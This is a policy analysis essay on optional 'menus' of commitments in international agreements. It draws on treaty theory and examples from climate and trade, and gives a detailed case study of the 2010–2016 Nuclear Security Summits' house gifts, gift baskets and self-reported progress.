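# Menus of Commitments at International Summits: Participation, Coherence and Verification, from Nuclear Security to AI Risk

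## What a menu of commitments is and why states use one

An international agreement binds only the states that consent to it, so negotiators who want every state to join can ask for no more than the least willing one will accept. If they ask for more, some states will stay out, possibly the ones whose conduct matters most. A menu of commitments is one way around this problem. Each state chooses which of several commitments to accept and still counts as a participant. The alternative is a single package, in which all parties must accept the same obligations.

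Both problems have arisen in environmental and trade diplomacy. The governments behind the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution, reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution kept rising, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recount in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but only 37 countries ended up with such cuts. The later and looser Paris Agreement has 195 signatories, by the count in Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024). A demanding text can also lead to no agreement at all. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened the Doha round of talks in 2001 on the principle that nothing would be agreed until everything was, and after 14 years they effectively gave up. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge blame the practice of deciding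 by consensus in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021).

Several forums have tried menus instead. At the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, groups of governments offered joint pledges, or "gift baskets", which other states could join or ignore. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 arms treaty, puts its rules on particular weapons into optional protocols. The Paris Agreement lets each state set its own climate target. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Egel (2016) saw the summits as part of a wider shift from standing institutions that seek consensus documents to looser groupings that rely on "opt-in" contributions, and found the same approach in the climate targets. Since 2023, governments have also held summits on the risks of artificial intelligence, where they face the same choice of form.

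### How menus differ

Negotiators can draft a fixed list of commitments together, as they did with the weapons protocols, or each state can write its own pledge, as with the climate targets. States that accept the same protocol have promised the same thing, so their commitments can be compared. A self-written pledge suits the state that wrote it, but outsiders may struggle to compare it with other states' pledges, let alone add them up.

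A menu may also have a common core of obligations that every participant must accept, whatever else it picks. A duty to report is a typical example. Some menus set a minimum number of choices. For example, a state that joins the weapons convention has to accept at least two of its protocols. If a menu has neither a common core nor a minimum, a government can attend the summit and count as a participant without committing to anything.

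Items on a menu can be legally binding or political, and one agreement can mix the two, for instance by pairing a non-binding target with a binding duty to report. States can also pledge alone or together. Diplomats at the Nuclear Security Summits called a single state's pledge a "house gift" and a joint pledge a "gift basket". A joint pledge lets each government see beforehand what the others will do, and some governments will not act without knowing this.

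In principle, governments could tailor terms even more closely by writing a separate treaty for every pair of states. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that a single agreement for everyone wastes incentives because it offers the same terms to states with very different costs of compliance, while many tailored agreements multiply the costs of negotiating. A menu is a compromise in which states negotiate once but can accept different terms.

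How well the compromise works depends on participation, depth, coherence and verification. Participation covers how many states join and whether they include the states whose conduct matters most. Depth is how far a commitment makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. A menu also raises concerns about coherence, which is how well different states' commitments fit together, without gaps or conflicts that defeat the purpose. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists incoherence and gaps among the dangers of spreading AI governance over many institutions. Verification is how others establish whether a state has done what it committed to do, which is likely to be harder when every state has promised something different.

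### Participation and depth

States generally comply with the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that enforcement matters little and that governments should manage occasional breaches rather than punish them. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high but disputed the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who compares concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestra rehearsals by three quarters. She counts few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise sign treaties they expect to keep, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little.

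This explains the interest in depth, as defined above by Downs and colleagues. They linked depth to enforcement with a model of two states that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more, for a while, by cheating on a partner who complies. Each keeps to the deal because the other threatens to return to high tariffs for some number of periods if it cheats. A 5 percent cut needs a threat of only two periods. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and even a threat to end cooperation for good can support a cut of no more than about 37 percent. Changing the model's assumptions would change these figures but not the conclusion that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement.

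The record of arms control mostly fits. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about the number the two sides already had or were building. The second allowed each side's nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, cut much deeper with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded this but doubted that the depth was real, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. This is the weakest part of their case because it comes close to explaining away the exceptions.

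Their main point still raises a problem for menus, because states that choose their own commitments can pick the easy ones within an agreement. When nearly every government keeps its summit pledges, those pledges may have been very easy to keep. Egel, who was enthusiastic about the gift baskets, also wondered whether their main value lay in getting states to take easy steps.

If deep commitments put states off, it seems that a deep agreement must start with few members. The same three scholars argued this in 1998, using a voting model that *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) describes in order to dispute. Suppose eleven states, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, can join an agreement whose members vote on one limit for all of them. The median member's preference wins. If all eleven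 join, the limit is the one the sixth state prefers, but if only the five that want the least pollution join, it is the third state's, which is far stricter.

Gilligan showed that this result depends on requiring every member to adopt the same limit. Suppose three states share a sea, and two are keen to clean it up while the third is reluctant. Letting the third join on lax terms gives the other two no reason to pollute more, because it wants to keep its own pollution high and has no interest in raising theirs. If its limit is below what it would otherwise have emitted, all three are better off.

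A numerical version has five states. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the smaller polluters proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. The proposer's best treaty includes everyone and reduces the total to about 2.18. The big polluter drops only to 1.34, while the proposer drops to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each. If the four smaller polluters exclude the fifth, the total is 3.47. The four also cut their emissions less, to a combined 1.47 instead of 0.84, because they no longer get anything from the fifth state in return.

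This result supports agreements with varied terms, but it doesn't prove that menus work. In the model, an agreement takes effect only if every invited state accepts, so no state can stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. Gilligan acknowledged this limitation, and in the example the big polluter would prefer to be left out. The proposer also sets every state's limit, and the other states can only accept or reject the deal. States that choose their own limits might choose very differently.

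The evidence from actual treaties is also somewhat uncertain. Gilligan cites the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer as a treaty that began with broad membership and no dispute about depth. When it took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals. Downs and colleagues cite the same treaty as a shallow one, because most of the cuts came before ratification. Both can be right, since a treaty may avoid the trade-off between breadth and depth because it requires little of its members.

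Statistical evidence on whether deeper commitments reduce participation is mixed. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared ratifications of 211 global environmental treaties up to 2006. Treaties with specific quantitative targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties with dispute settlement provisions had 29 percent more ratifications, and those with assistance for developing countries had more than seven times as many. This is only weak evidence that states object to precise targets but not to inspection, which would allow a menu to leave targets open and put monitoring in the common core. The study recorded only whether a treaty had monitoring and enforcement provisions, and Bernauer and colleagues could not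 rule out that most of them were nominal. The data also leave out negotiations that collapsed before producing a treaty.

Bearce and colleagues estimated how much membership of the WTO, and of the trade agreement that preceded it, raised trade between members in each year. Both had their strongest effect when they had the fewest members, and the effect became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. Their explanation is that consensus gave every newcomer a veto over new rules and, for a long time, over the enforcement of old ones. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, likewise expect the trade-off in the first agreement that a large and varied group of states concludes, but not in follow-up agreements. Baccini, Dür and Elsig found in *The politics of trade agreement design* (2015) that, at least in trade, deep agreements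 also tend to be flexible. All this is roughly what one would expect if Gilligan is right that the trade-off arises where many different states must agree on one text.

### Five states and a menu

A small example shows how a menu can increase states' total effort, which is the measure that matters here. Five states will accept effort levels of at most 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. A single package sets one level for all participants, so a state joins only if that level is within its limit, and states that stay out make no effort.

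| Arrangement | States that join | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Single package at level 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Single package at level 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Single package at level 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Single package at level 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Single package at level 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Menu, each state at its own limit | 5 | 20 |

The best single package requires 6 from each state, and two states accept it, for a total of 12. The menu raises the total to 20, because the three reluctant states contribute 6 between them instead of nothing and the keenest state gives 8 instead of 6.

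The figure of 20 assumes that every state pledges as much as it is willing to do, but a menu doesn't require this. If each state pledges half its limit, the total is 10, less than the single package would achieve. The menu achieves more than the package only if states together pledge more than 60 percent of the total they would accept.

Harstad has a model of this problem, built with the Paris Agreement in mind. A country that sets its own pledge gives some weight, w, to the welfare of the other members. A w of 1 stands for a fully negotiated treaty, and a lower w for self-set pledges. Each member then contributes

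x = w(m − 1)c/b

where m is the number of members, c is what a country gains from a unit of another country's effort, and b measures how fast the cost of effort rises. A lower w means a smaller pledge for any given membership. It also makes membership cheaper, and countries are willing to belong as long as m is no greater than 1 + 2/w. With w at 1, that allows three members. With w at 0.1, it allows 21. Putting these numbers back into the formula gives a contribution of 2c/b per member in both cases, so the total rises from 6c/b to 42c/b. The looser procedure loses nothing per member once the extra members have arrived.

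That result holds only if there are many countries. If only five countries matter, a w of 0.1 brings in all five at 0.4c/b each, for a total of 2c/b, a third of what three countries would have done under the negotiated treaty. Harstad therefore favours the broad and shallow design where there are many potential members and few that would join whatever the terms. But Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, found in a related model that the small Kyoto-style coalition leaves countries better off than the large Paris-style one in a large set of economies.

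### When the least careful state decides

So far this section has assumed that every unit of effort counts the same, whoever supplies it. For many problems that is not true, and the structure of the problem determines what a menu can achieve. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorted global problems by how the efforts of different states combine. Sometimes one state's effort is enough. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives the example of a missile system to deflect an asteroid. Any country able to build one would gain more than it spent, even if nobody helped. When a state gains from acting alone, a menu is easy to fill, but many of the commitments may be shallow, and each capable state would still prefer that another one paid. Ozone depletion and climate change resemble the five-state example, because the combined effort of many states matters and a few small ones can stay out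 without much harm.

Eradicating a disease such as polio, by contrast, succeeds only if every country does its part, because one country that lets the virus circulate can undo the work of the rest. Suppose the five states face a problem of this type, so that everyone's safety equals the effort of the least careful state. Under the menu, the states still contribute 20 units of effort in total, but everyone's safety is only 1. A single package at level 1 would provide the same safety with 5 units, so the other 15 are wasted.

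A long list of generous pledges would be misleading here, because safety depends only on the weakest state. Safety doubles if that state moves from 1 to 2, but does not change if the strongest moves from 8 to 80. The strong states would do better to spend their surplus on helping the weakest one, and a menu can allow for this by including pledges of money or technical help. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance has a large effect on ratification, which suggests that such offers do persuade states to join. But a menu should not let the weakest state decline the one item on which everybody depends.

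### When rivals must match each other

In some agreements, states promise not to do something, such as build a weapon, that would give them an edge over a rival. Barrett classes this as a problem of mutual restraint. A state that holds back alone may end up worse off than if nobody had, so its willingness to hold back depends on what the others do.

Suppose now that each of the five states will pledge only as much as every other state does, up to its own limit. The state with a limit of 8 cuts its offer to 6, because no other state will go higher. The next highest limit is 3, so the top two states come down to 3, then to 2 with the third state, and finally to 1. Every state now offers 1, and the total has fallen from 20 to 5. The total falls only to 18 if the rivalry is confined to the two strongest states. Those two can make a joint pledge of 6 each, on condition that the other keeps to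 it, while the remaining three pledge 1, 2 and 3 as before. A menu can therefore work despite some rivalry, provided that it contains a matched item and the rival states take it.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested a matching rule in the laboratory. They put 212 people into groups of four to negotiate contributions to a common project. Group members had different endowments, costs and benefits, and could decline to take part. In the first version, each person made an individual commitment. In the second, the group had to agree unanimously on a tailored contribution for each member. In the third, each person proposed a minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who took part.

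When commitments were enforceable, contributions averaged 40 percent of the socially best level under individual commitments, 33 percent under tailored ones and 73 percent under a common minimum. Tailored commitments did worst because only 43 percent of the negotiations ended in an agreement. Participation was nearly as high under the common minimum (82 percent) as under individual commitments (83 percent) or tailored ones (88 percent). The common minimum succeeded because the person making the lowest proposal knows that raising it will raise everyone else's contribution too, and that nobody can end up contributing more than the rest. It also did best when the experimenters removed enforcement.

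This is the best evidence against menus in the literature on their design. It also casts doubt on Gilligan's model, in which the proposer finds the right limit for each state and the others accept in the first round. Real people with the same freedom to tailor limits failed to agree more than half the time.

A uniform rule is not always better. The four people in the laboratory had no parliaments to satisfy, and each stood to gain from a high common level once the others were bound to it. If the original five states were under the same rule, and their limits stayed fixed whatever the others did, the least willing state would propose 1. The others would then be committed to a minimum of 1, and any effort above that would be as voluntary as it is under a menu. The effect of a uniform rule therefore depends largely on why a state is reluctant. A state that fears rivals will take advantage of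 its restraint may agree to do more if the rule binds them equally, but the rule gives no such reason to a state that simply does not want what the others want.

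## The Nuclear Security Summits: what states pledged and who took part

A terrorist group that wanted a nuclear bomb would have to steal or buy the material for one, because only states have built the large, costly plants that produce highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Rohlfing, in *Nuclear Security Summits*, put the world's stock of these materials in 2016 at more than 1,800 tonnes, spread over hundreds of sites in 24 countries. Most of it belongs to military programmes. The rest includes fuel for civilian research reactors, which the United States and the Soviet Union sold around the world during the Cold War. A thief needs only one badly guarded site and can carry the material across a border, so every country's safety depends most on the country that guards its material least carefully.

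Fear of nuclear terrorism grew sharply after 2001. In 1986 American intelligence analysts judged that a capable group could probably set off a nuclear device if it obtained the material. They thought most terrorists would not want to, because mass killing would lose them sympathisers. The attacks of September 11 made that hard to believe, as Tobey (2016) recounts in *Descending From the Summit*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also confirmed 16 cases between 1993 and 2013 in which people illegally held highly enriched uranium or plutonium, according to Loukianova in *Improving Nuclear Security*.

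Despite this, no treaty specified how well states had to guard the material. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dealt mainly with civilian material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to domestic storage and use, but too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Even the amended text lets each state set its own security rules and does not cover military stocks, which make up about 83 percent of the total. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires "appropriate, effective" protection without defining those terms. Belgium decided to post armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the Paris attacks of November 2015, although some of those sites held highly enriched uranium.

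Laura Holgate, the chief American organiser of the summits, blames this gap on the belief that nuclear security is each state's own business (essay in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, *The Nuclear Security Summits*, 2018). Loukianova notes that governments, by contrast, broadly agree on the danger of another nuclear accident like Chernobyl and have accepted some common safety rules as a result.

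### Why Obama chose a summit

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised to host a summit on nuclear security within the next year. A summit was not an obvious choice, because nuclear security is technical and officials far below the head of government make most of the decisions about it. Tobey notes that diplomats also prefer to keep leaders in reserve, because a failure to agree at that level can close off other routes to a deal.

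A senior American official gave Tobey several reasons for taking the risk. One was that Obama was popular and other leaders wanted to be seen with him. The Pew Research Center found that confidence in the American president rose by an average of more than 38 points across 24 countries between 2008 and 2009. Another was that a summit could produce results within months, whereas a treaty would take years. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, add that Washington was sceptical of treaties in any case.

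The summit also created a deadline. Projects to remove uranium or convert reactors were waiting for final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons, and a leader about to meet Obama would want something to announce. Gary Samore, who managed the summits during Obama's first term, called them an "action forcing event" and said the idea of house gifts came from this.

### The guest list, the sherpas and the communiqué

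The hosts chose which states to invite. Holgate explains that a meeting of almost 200 leaders would have been too unwieldy, while other states would have seen a small, like-minded group as less legitimate. The organisers therefore sought a range of regions, ideologies and experiences of nuclear weapons and energy. Forty-seven states attended the first summit, in Washington in April 2010, and 38 of them sent their head of state or government. Most of the 47 had weapons-usable material. Israel, India and Pakistan attended even though they are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The organisers did not invite Iran or North Korea, so North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state missing.

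South Korea, which hosted the second summit in 2012, added Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, for a total of 53 states. All 53 went to The Hague in 2014, and all except Russia went to Washington in 2016. The selection caused some resentment among the states left out. Holgate counts it among the reasons nuclear security has not had the priority many participants hoped for.

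Leaders had little time to negotiate at the summits. If each delegation in 2010 had spoken for ten minutes, the speeches alone would have lasted about eight hours. Officials called "sherpas" therefore prepared the summits and negotiated on their leaders' behalf. Their deputies were called "sous-sherpas", and the officials below them were called "yaks". Before the Hague summit, for example, the sherpas met in Ottawa in October 2013 and in Bangkok in January 2014.

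Their main joint task was the communiqué, which every participant had to approve. In 2010 they argued over how to describe the link between nuclear security and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and over whether to mention military material. They included it in a sentence about each state's responsibility for all nuclear materials, including those in weapons. Before the 2016 summit, American officials wanted leaders to declare that a head of government cannot delegate responsibility for nuclear security. But after the other governments had given their views, the leaders declared only that they were "conscious of our responsibility".

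### House gifts: the example of Ukraine

The American hosts encouraged leaders to bring "house gifts" to the 2010 summit, which were specific actions that their country would take or had recently completed. A country could offer these without anyone else's approval. Thirty countries announced 67 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

One of the most prominent pledges came from Ukraine, which promised to give up half of its highly enriched uranium by the end of 2010 and the rest by 2012. An American programme, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, had already been helping other countries since 2004 to remove civilian highly enriched uranium and convert the reactors that used it. Ukraine had removed all of its stock by the Seoul summit in March 2012. Two years later Russia seized Crimea and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. Cann and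 colleagues argue that the conflict would have raised the risk of theft if the uranium had still been there, which seems right.

Other gifts were much smaller. In 2010 Norway promised the IAEA's nuclear security fund $3.3 million over four years, and in 2014 Finland offered to host the next plenary meeting of an international group on nuclear terrorism. A simple count of pledges gives Finland's offer the same weight as Ukraine's pledge on uranium.

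### Gift baskets: from proposal to signature

Many states had carried out their first house gifts by 2012, and at the Seoul summit groups of them began to make joint pledges, called gift baskets. Any participant could propose one. No rule set a basket's format or what it should achieve, and the only real requirement was that other countries supported it. The sherpas set aside time at their planning meetings for governments to present proposals, hear comments and recruit supporters, though much of this work happened outside the formal meetings.

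Indonesia's basket concerned national law. A government that wanted to bring its laws into line with the nuclear security treaties had to piece together its obligations from many conventions, resolutions and IAEA guides. Indonesia proposed a single "legislation kit" and explained the need for it in a non-paper, an informal, non-binding document. Eighteen states, including the United States, Japan, Turkey and Vietnam, signed the joint statement in Seoul.

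Indonesia drafted the text afterwards with VERTIC, a non-profit organisation that helps states carry out international agreements, and they sent a first version to the signatories for comment in August 2013. The signatories met in November to discuss it, and the comment period closed at the end of the year, as Cann, Davenport and Williams (2014) report in *The Nuclear Security Summit*. By March 2015 more than a dozen countries had asked for reviews to find gaps in their laws, according to a follow-up report of the same title by Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015). Signing required very little of the 18 states, since none of them had to change a law, but the group produced a text that any state could use, whether or not it had signed.

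States could also join a basket after a summit. Britain led one on keeping sensitive nuclear information out of the wrong hands, which 31 states signed in Seoul, and left it open to others. Israel joined in 2013, and Belgium and Romania announced at the Bangkok meeting that they would sign, bringing the total to 34. Signatories could choose from a menu of 13 actions, such as following IAEA guidance on computer security or exchanging good practices with industry, so two states could sign the same basket and do quite different things.

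In other baskets, the states' contributions complemented one another. Many research reactors need a denser fuel before they can stop using highly enriched uranium, and four countries divided the work of developing one. The United States supplied 110 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which is of no use in a bomb. South Korea turned it into 100 kilograms of powder, which a French manufacturer would make into fuel, and France and Belgium were to test the fuel in their reactors. An early test failed, but the work continued, and Germany joined in 2014. Each country's task depended on the one before, so it would have been obvious at once if a country had not done its part.

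In most of the texts, states pledged less. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Enhancing the Security of the Maritime Supply Chain* (2014) "records the intent" of 13 countries to "seek enhanced measures" against nuclear smuggling by sea. Some other texts only described what the signatories were already doing elsewhere.

The baskets on radioactive sources became more demanding between 2012 and 2014, and many of the signatories changed. Hospitals and factories use these sources. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb from them, but a terrorist could scatter their contents with ordinary explosives. In 2012 Germany led a basket that encouraged states to join a treaty on nuclear terrorism and to keep registers of their strongest sources. Twenty-four states signed it. In 2014 the United States led a successor whose signatories promised to secure all sources in the most dangerous category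 by 2016. Nine of the original 24 did not sign, among them Finland, Indonesia, Poland and Switzerland. Eight others joined, including the United States, Britain and Turkey, so the total fell by only one, to 23.

The other 23 states went ahead without the nine. The record does not show why the nine held back, and some may have objected to the new text for reasons unrelated to its firmness. Still, their refusal is roughly what one would expect if a firmer commitment puts some states off.

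### What the totals show

| Summit | States | National pledges | Gift baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | more than 70 | none |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | more than 100 | 13 |
| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | more than 100 | 14 |
| Washington, 2016 | 52 | about 12 | 18 |

The pledge figures are Tobey's. For 2016, the Arms Control Association counts 21 gift baskets instead of 18. The organisers' list, the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Gift Baskets*, also has 21 entries, but three of them, an appendix and two sets of good-practice guidance, belong to other statements. There were fewer separate subjects than baskets, because states often renewed a basket at the next summit. Eight of the 14 baskets in 2014 updated earlier ones.

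Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 commitments over the four summits, with between 8 and 30 for each state and an average of 18. Tobey counts far fewer, with nearly 300 national commitments and nearly 50 joint ones. Holgate describes the 935 as house gifts that governments presented in leaders' statements or national progress reports. Such reports cover finished and continuing work as well as new promises, which may explain much of the difference. Tobey warns that even the lower figures are uncertain, because it is sometimes hard to tell a new commitment from an effort already under way. Neither total is a good measure of what the summits achieved.

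The number of countries that hold weapons-usable material is a more meaningful measure. According to Loukianova, more than 50 countries held it in the early 1990s. By 2018 the number was 22. About eight countries gave up their material during the summit years: Cann and colleagues' 2016 report counts 32 countries with such material in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015. Another 16 countries and Taiwan had given up their stocks between 1992 and 2009, before the first summit. Kutchesfahani and colleagues nevertheless present the fall from more than 50 to 22 as a result of the summit commitments.

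Some sources give a higher figure for the same years. Tobey, for instance, writes that 13 countries and Taiwan gave up all their highly enriched uranium during the summits. The two figures measure different things, since a country can give up its last highly enriched uranium and still hold plutonium, and the early count that Loukianova cites includes only countries with more than a kilogram of material.

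Tobey puts the material that countries sent to secure storage in the United States or Russia at just over three tonnes, less than 0.2 percent of the world's stock. Weight alone is an incomplete measure of the value of these removals, however. A country that has given up its last uranium has none left to steal, and a few kilograms in a poorly guarded laboratory may be a greater danger than many tonnes in a well-guarded weapons plant.

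The summits' other main success was the amendment to the physical protection convention. Ratifications rose five-fold from 2009 to reach the 101 it needed to take effect, which it did in May 2016. Of the participating states, 18 had ratified it before the summits began, and another 26 had pledged to and done so by March 2016. The other 57 ratifications, more than half the total, came from countries that were not at the summits. Rohlfing credits governments and campaign groups with using the summits' momentum to recruit these countries. That may well be true, but the figures would look much the same if the amendment had been gaining members anyway.

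The summit states were also slow to act on the amendment, which in Seoul they had aimed to bring into force by 2014. The United States pledged to ratify it in 2010 and again in 2012, but had still not done so when leaders met in The Hague, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in *Nuclear Summit Showed Continued Commitment to Global Security, Questions Remain* (2014).

### Who stayed out of the gift baskets

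Almost every state with weapons-usable material came to the summits, but not all of them signed the joint pledges. In 2012, 42 of the 53 participants signed at least one, according to Cann and colleagues (the Arms Control Association says 48). The states with the largest stocks varied widely in how many they signed. In 2014 the United States signed all but two. Russia, which has more nuclear material than any other country, signed one, and so did Pakistan, whose stock was growing fastest. Contreras (2014) found in *Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments* that China and India signed none.

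Russia signed only one joint statement, about the work of an existing initiative against nuclear terrorism, and Pakistan signed only one, about training centres. Neither country signed the most important joint statement of 2014, in which 35 states committed to putting the IAEA's security recommendations into their national rules. Of the eight nuclear-armed states at the summit, the United States, Britain, France and Israel signed it that year, and China and India joined two years later.

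Every relevant state except North Korea and perhaps Iran attended the 2014 summit, but attendance is the least demanding measure of participation. Half of the nuclear-armed states present joined the most demanding joint pledge.

### The case for the model

Rohlfing, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that ran expert meetings alongside the summits, makes the fullest case for gift baskets. Governments that want to go further than the communiqué can do so together without waiting for the rest. A country that cares about a particular issue can also take the lead on it. Norway, for example, had long wanted more than the communiqués, which only encouraged states to use less highly enriched uranium where feasible. In 2016 it drafted a basket on minimising and eventually ending civilian use. A small group can also try out an idea that others may adopt when ready, whereas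 a consensus on anything new could take decades.

Cann and colleagues also favour the model as a practical way to make progress on problems where states need to act together but nobody can force them to. Egel points out that the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments against infectious disease, adopted the idea under the name "action packages".

Critics reply that a piecemeal approach does not suit a problem in which a single theft could be catastrophic. Rohlfing accepts that gift baskets need underlying common rules and cites the amended convention as an example. This only partly answers the critics, because the convention lets each state set its own standard of protection. Cann and her co-authors, though otherwise enthusiastic, also concede in their 2015 report that joint pledges let less motivated countries "fall through the cracks".

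The critics are probably right about the baskets on standards and good practice, which mostly attracted states that were already keen. Their criticism is weaker for the house gifts. Ukraine, Mexico and Vietnam removed all their highly enriched uranium, and each removal eliminated a possible target for theft. A menu can therefore address weak links if the states concerned choose the right commitments.

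### How much credit the summits deserve

Tobey's account makes it hard to say how much of this the summits caused. Before the first one, many security upgrades, reactor conversions and removals were already in preparation and lacked only final approval. By the end of 2008, American programmes had converted 52 research reactors in 30 countries, taken nearly two tonnes of material to secure storage, and completed security upgrades at 148 Russian sites. Tobey helped run these programmes as a senior official from 2006 to 2009 and so had some reason to stress their achievements, but the paper is generally favourable to the summits.

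Summits can be credited with work they did not start. The Arms Control Association's list of accomplishments for the 2014 summit includes the end of a deal under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium for use in American power stations, by far the largest quantity of material on any of the summit lists. But the deal was between two countries and had run for well over a decade. Russia had already diluted nearly 400 of the 500 tonnes by the end of 2008, before the first summit.

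A rough comparison of rates is more favourable. Between 1992 and 2009, about one country or territory a year gave up its weapons-usable material. From 2010 to 2015, the rate was about four every three years. The increase is modest, and the figures for the two periods come from different sources. But the later removals may have been harder, because governments tend to do the easy ones first. Reactor conversions, however, fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the five years after. Tobey adds that more reactors closed in the later period and that some of the remaining conversions faced technical obstacles.

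The summits most plausibly led many governments to do sooner what they already meant to do. Tobey believes this, and Samore's remark about an action-forcing event implies it. Removing material sooner can still be very valuable. Ukraine might well have given up its uranium eventually, but removing it would have been far more difficult after 2014.

### Why states could act alone

Tobey's second point limits where else the model can be used. A government that guards its nuclear material better is somewhat safer even if no other government follows, and it loses nothing to its rivals by going first. The cost is small compared with most nuclear budgets and tiny compared with the damage from a nuclear attack. In arms control, trade and climate policy, by contrast, a state that acts alone may weaken its defences or its industries. Tobey concludes that house gifts and gift baskets worked because the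 participants' interests coincided.

The summits therefore avoided the hardest problem in the theory of menus. A state did not need to withhold its pledge until a rival matched it, and it had little temptation to break the pledge afterwards. The link that Downs and colleagues drew between depth and enforcement does not hold where cheating brings no advantage, so a pledge can change a state's conduct considerably without enforcement.

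Governments may have needed a summit to act in their own interest because the danger was remote. Tobey regards complacency as the greatest threat to nuclear security, and in one survey, security officials in many countries thought nuclear theft or sabotage implausible. The summits made leaders pay attention to a subject they would otherwise have left to technicians, and officials had to brief them on it. If inattention was the main obstacle, a deadline and an audience could do much to remove it, but they would have much less effect on a state that had considered the matter and preferred not to change.

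Rohlfing wants gift baskets for deep cuts in carbon emissions and for arms control, including at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where consensus rules have blocked progress for two decades. These are the fields in which Tobey says a state loses by acting alone.

The summits test Tobey's argument, because the participants' interests did not coincide on everything. In 2016 some of them tried to have South America, Central and Eastern Europe, and Southeast Asia formally recognised as zones free of highly enriched uranium. All three regions had given up the material or were about to. Holgate reports that the effort failed because certain countries wanted to keep the option of using it in naval reactors. Military stocks were even harder to address, because states with nuclear weapons regard secrecy as part of their protection and the IAEA has no authority over the material in their weapons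 programmes. In 2014 a group of countries offered a gift basket that called for a comprehensive approach, covering military as well as civilian material, but the United States did not sign it.

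## The Nuclear Security Summits: how pledges were checked and what lasted

The summits had no inspectors and no common procedure for following up on pledges. Most of what outsiders know about whether states kept them comes from national progress reports, which governments wrote about themselves and presented at later summits. The reports were voluntary, but all 53 states issued at least one, and about 50 reports were presented at each of the last three summits, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues.

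Before the Seoul summit, states rejected a proposal for a common reporting form. Each government therefore decided what to cover in its report and could leave out any pledge it had not acted on. Many reports became longer and more precise in 2014 and 2016 but remained hard to compare.

A few gift baskets had their own arrangements for tracking progress. Britain asked the signatories of its basket on sensitive nuclear information to send it progress reports, and 21 of the more than 30 countries that signed had done so by the Hague summit.

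### How outsiders counted

The Arms Control Association and its partner organisations turned this material into a series of public assessments. Their researchers read the summit documents, added statements governments had made at IAEA meetings, and contacted officials to confirm details. For the 2018 edition, they sent each country's draft profile to its embassy in Washington for corrections and suggestions of further projects, but the researchers decided what to include. This was a sensible way to catch mistakes and omissions, but an embassy has little reason to point out a pledge its government has broken.

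The 2018 profiles have other limits. The date beside an entry is the year a state announced something, which may not be the year it acted. The profiles also list the joint statements each state signed, but do not assess whether the state carried them out.

Cann and colleagues followed up on each joint statement in 2015, and their report shows how little can be learned from public records. All 23 states that promised in 2014 to secure their most dangerous radioactive sources had told the IAEA that they supported its code of conduct on such sources. But the agency does not publish the dates of these notices, so outsiders could not tell whether any of the states had sent theirs after making the promise.

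Cann and her co-authors concluded that joint statements with clear goals and plans for follow-up did better than vague ones. That is plausible, but the method probably exaggerates the difference, because researchers have less to look for when a pledge is vague and may miss real progress.

### 935 commitments or 935 actions?

The 2018 report counts more than 935 commitments, but its accompanying press release, the Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018), says the summits led states to take "more than 935 actions". These claims differ because a government may act on a commitment years after announcing it, or not at all.

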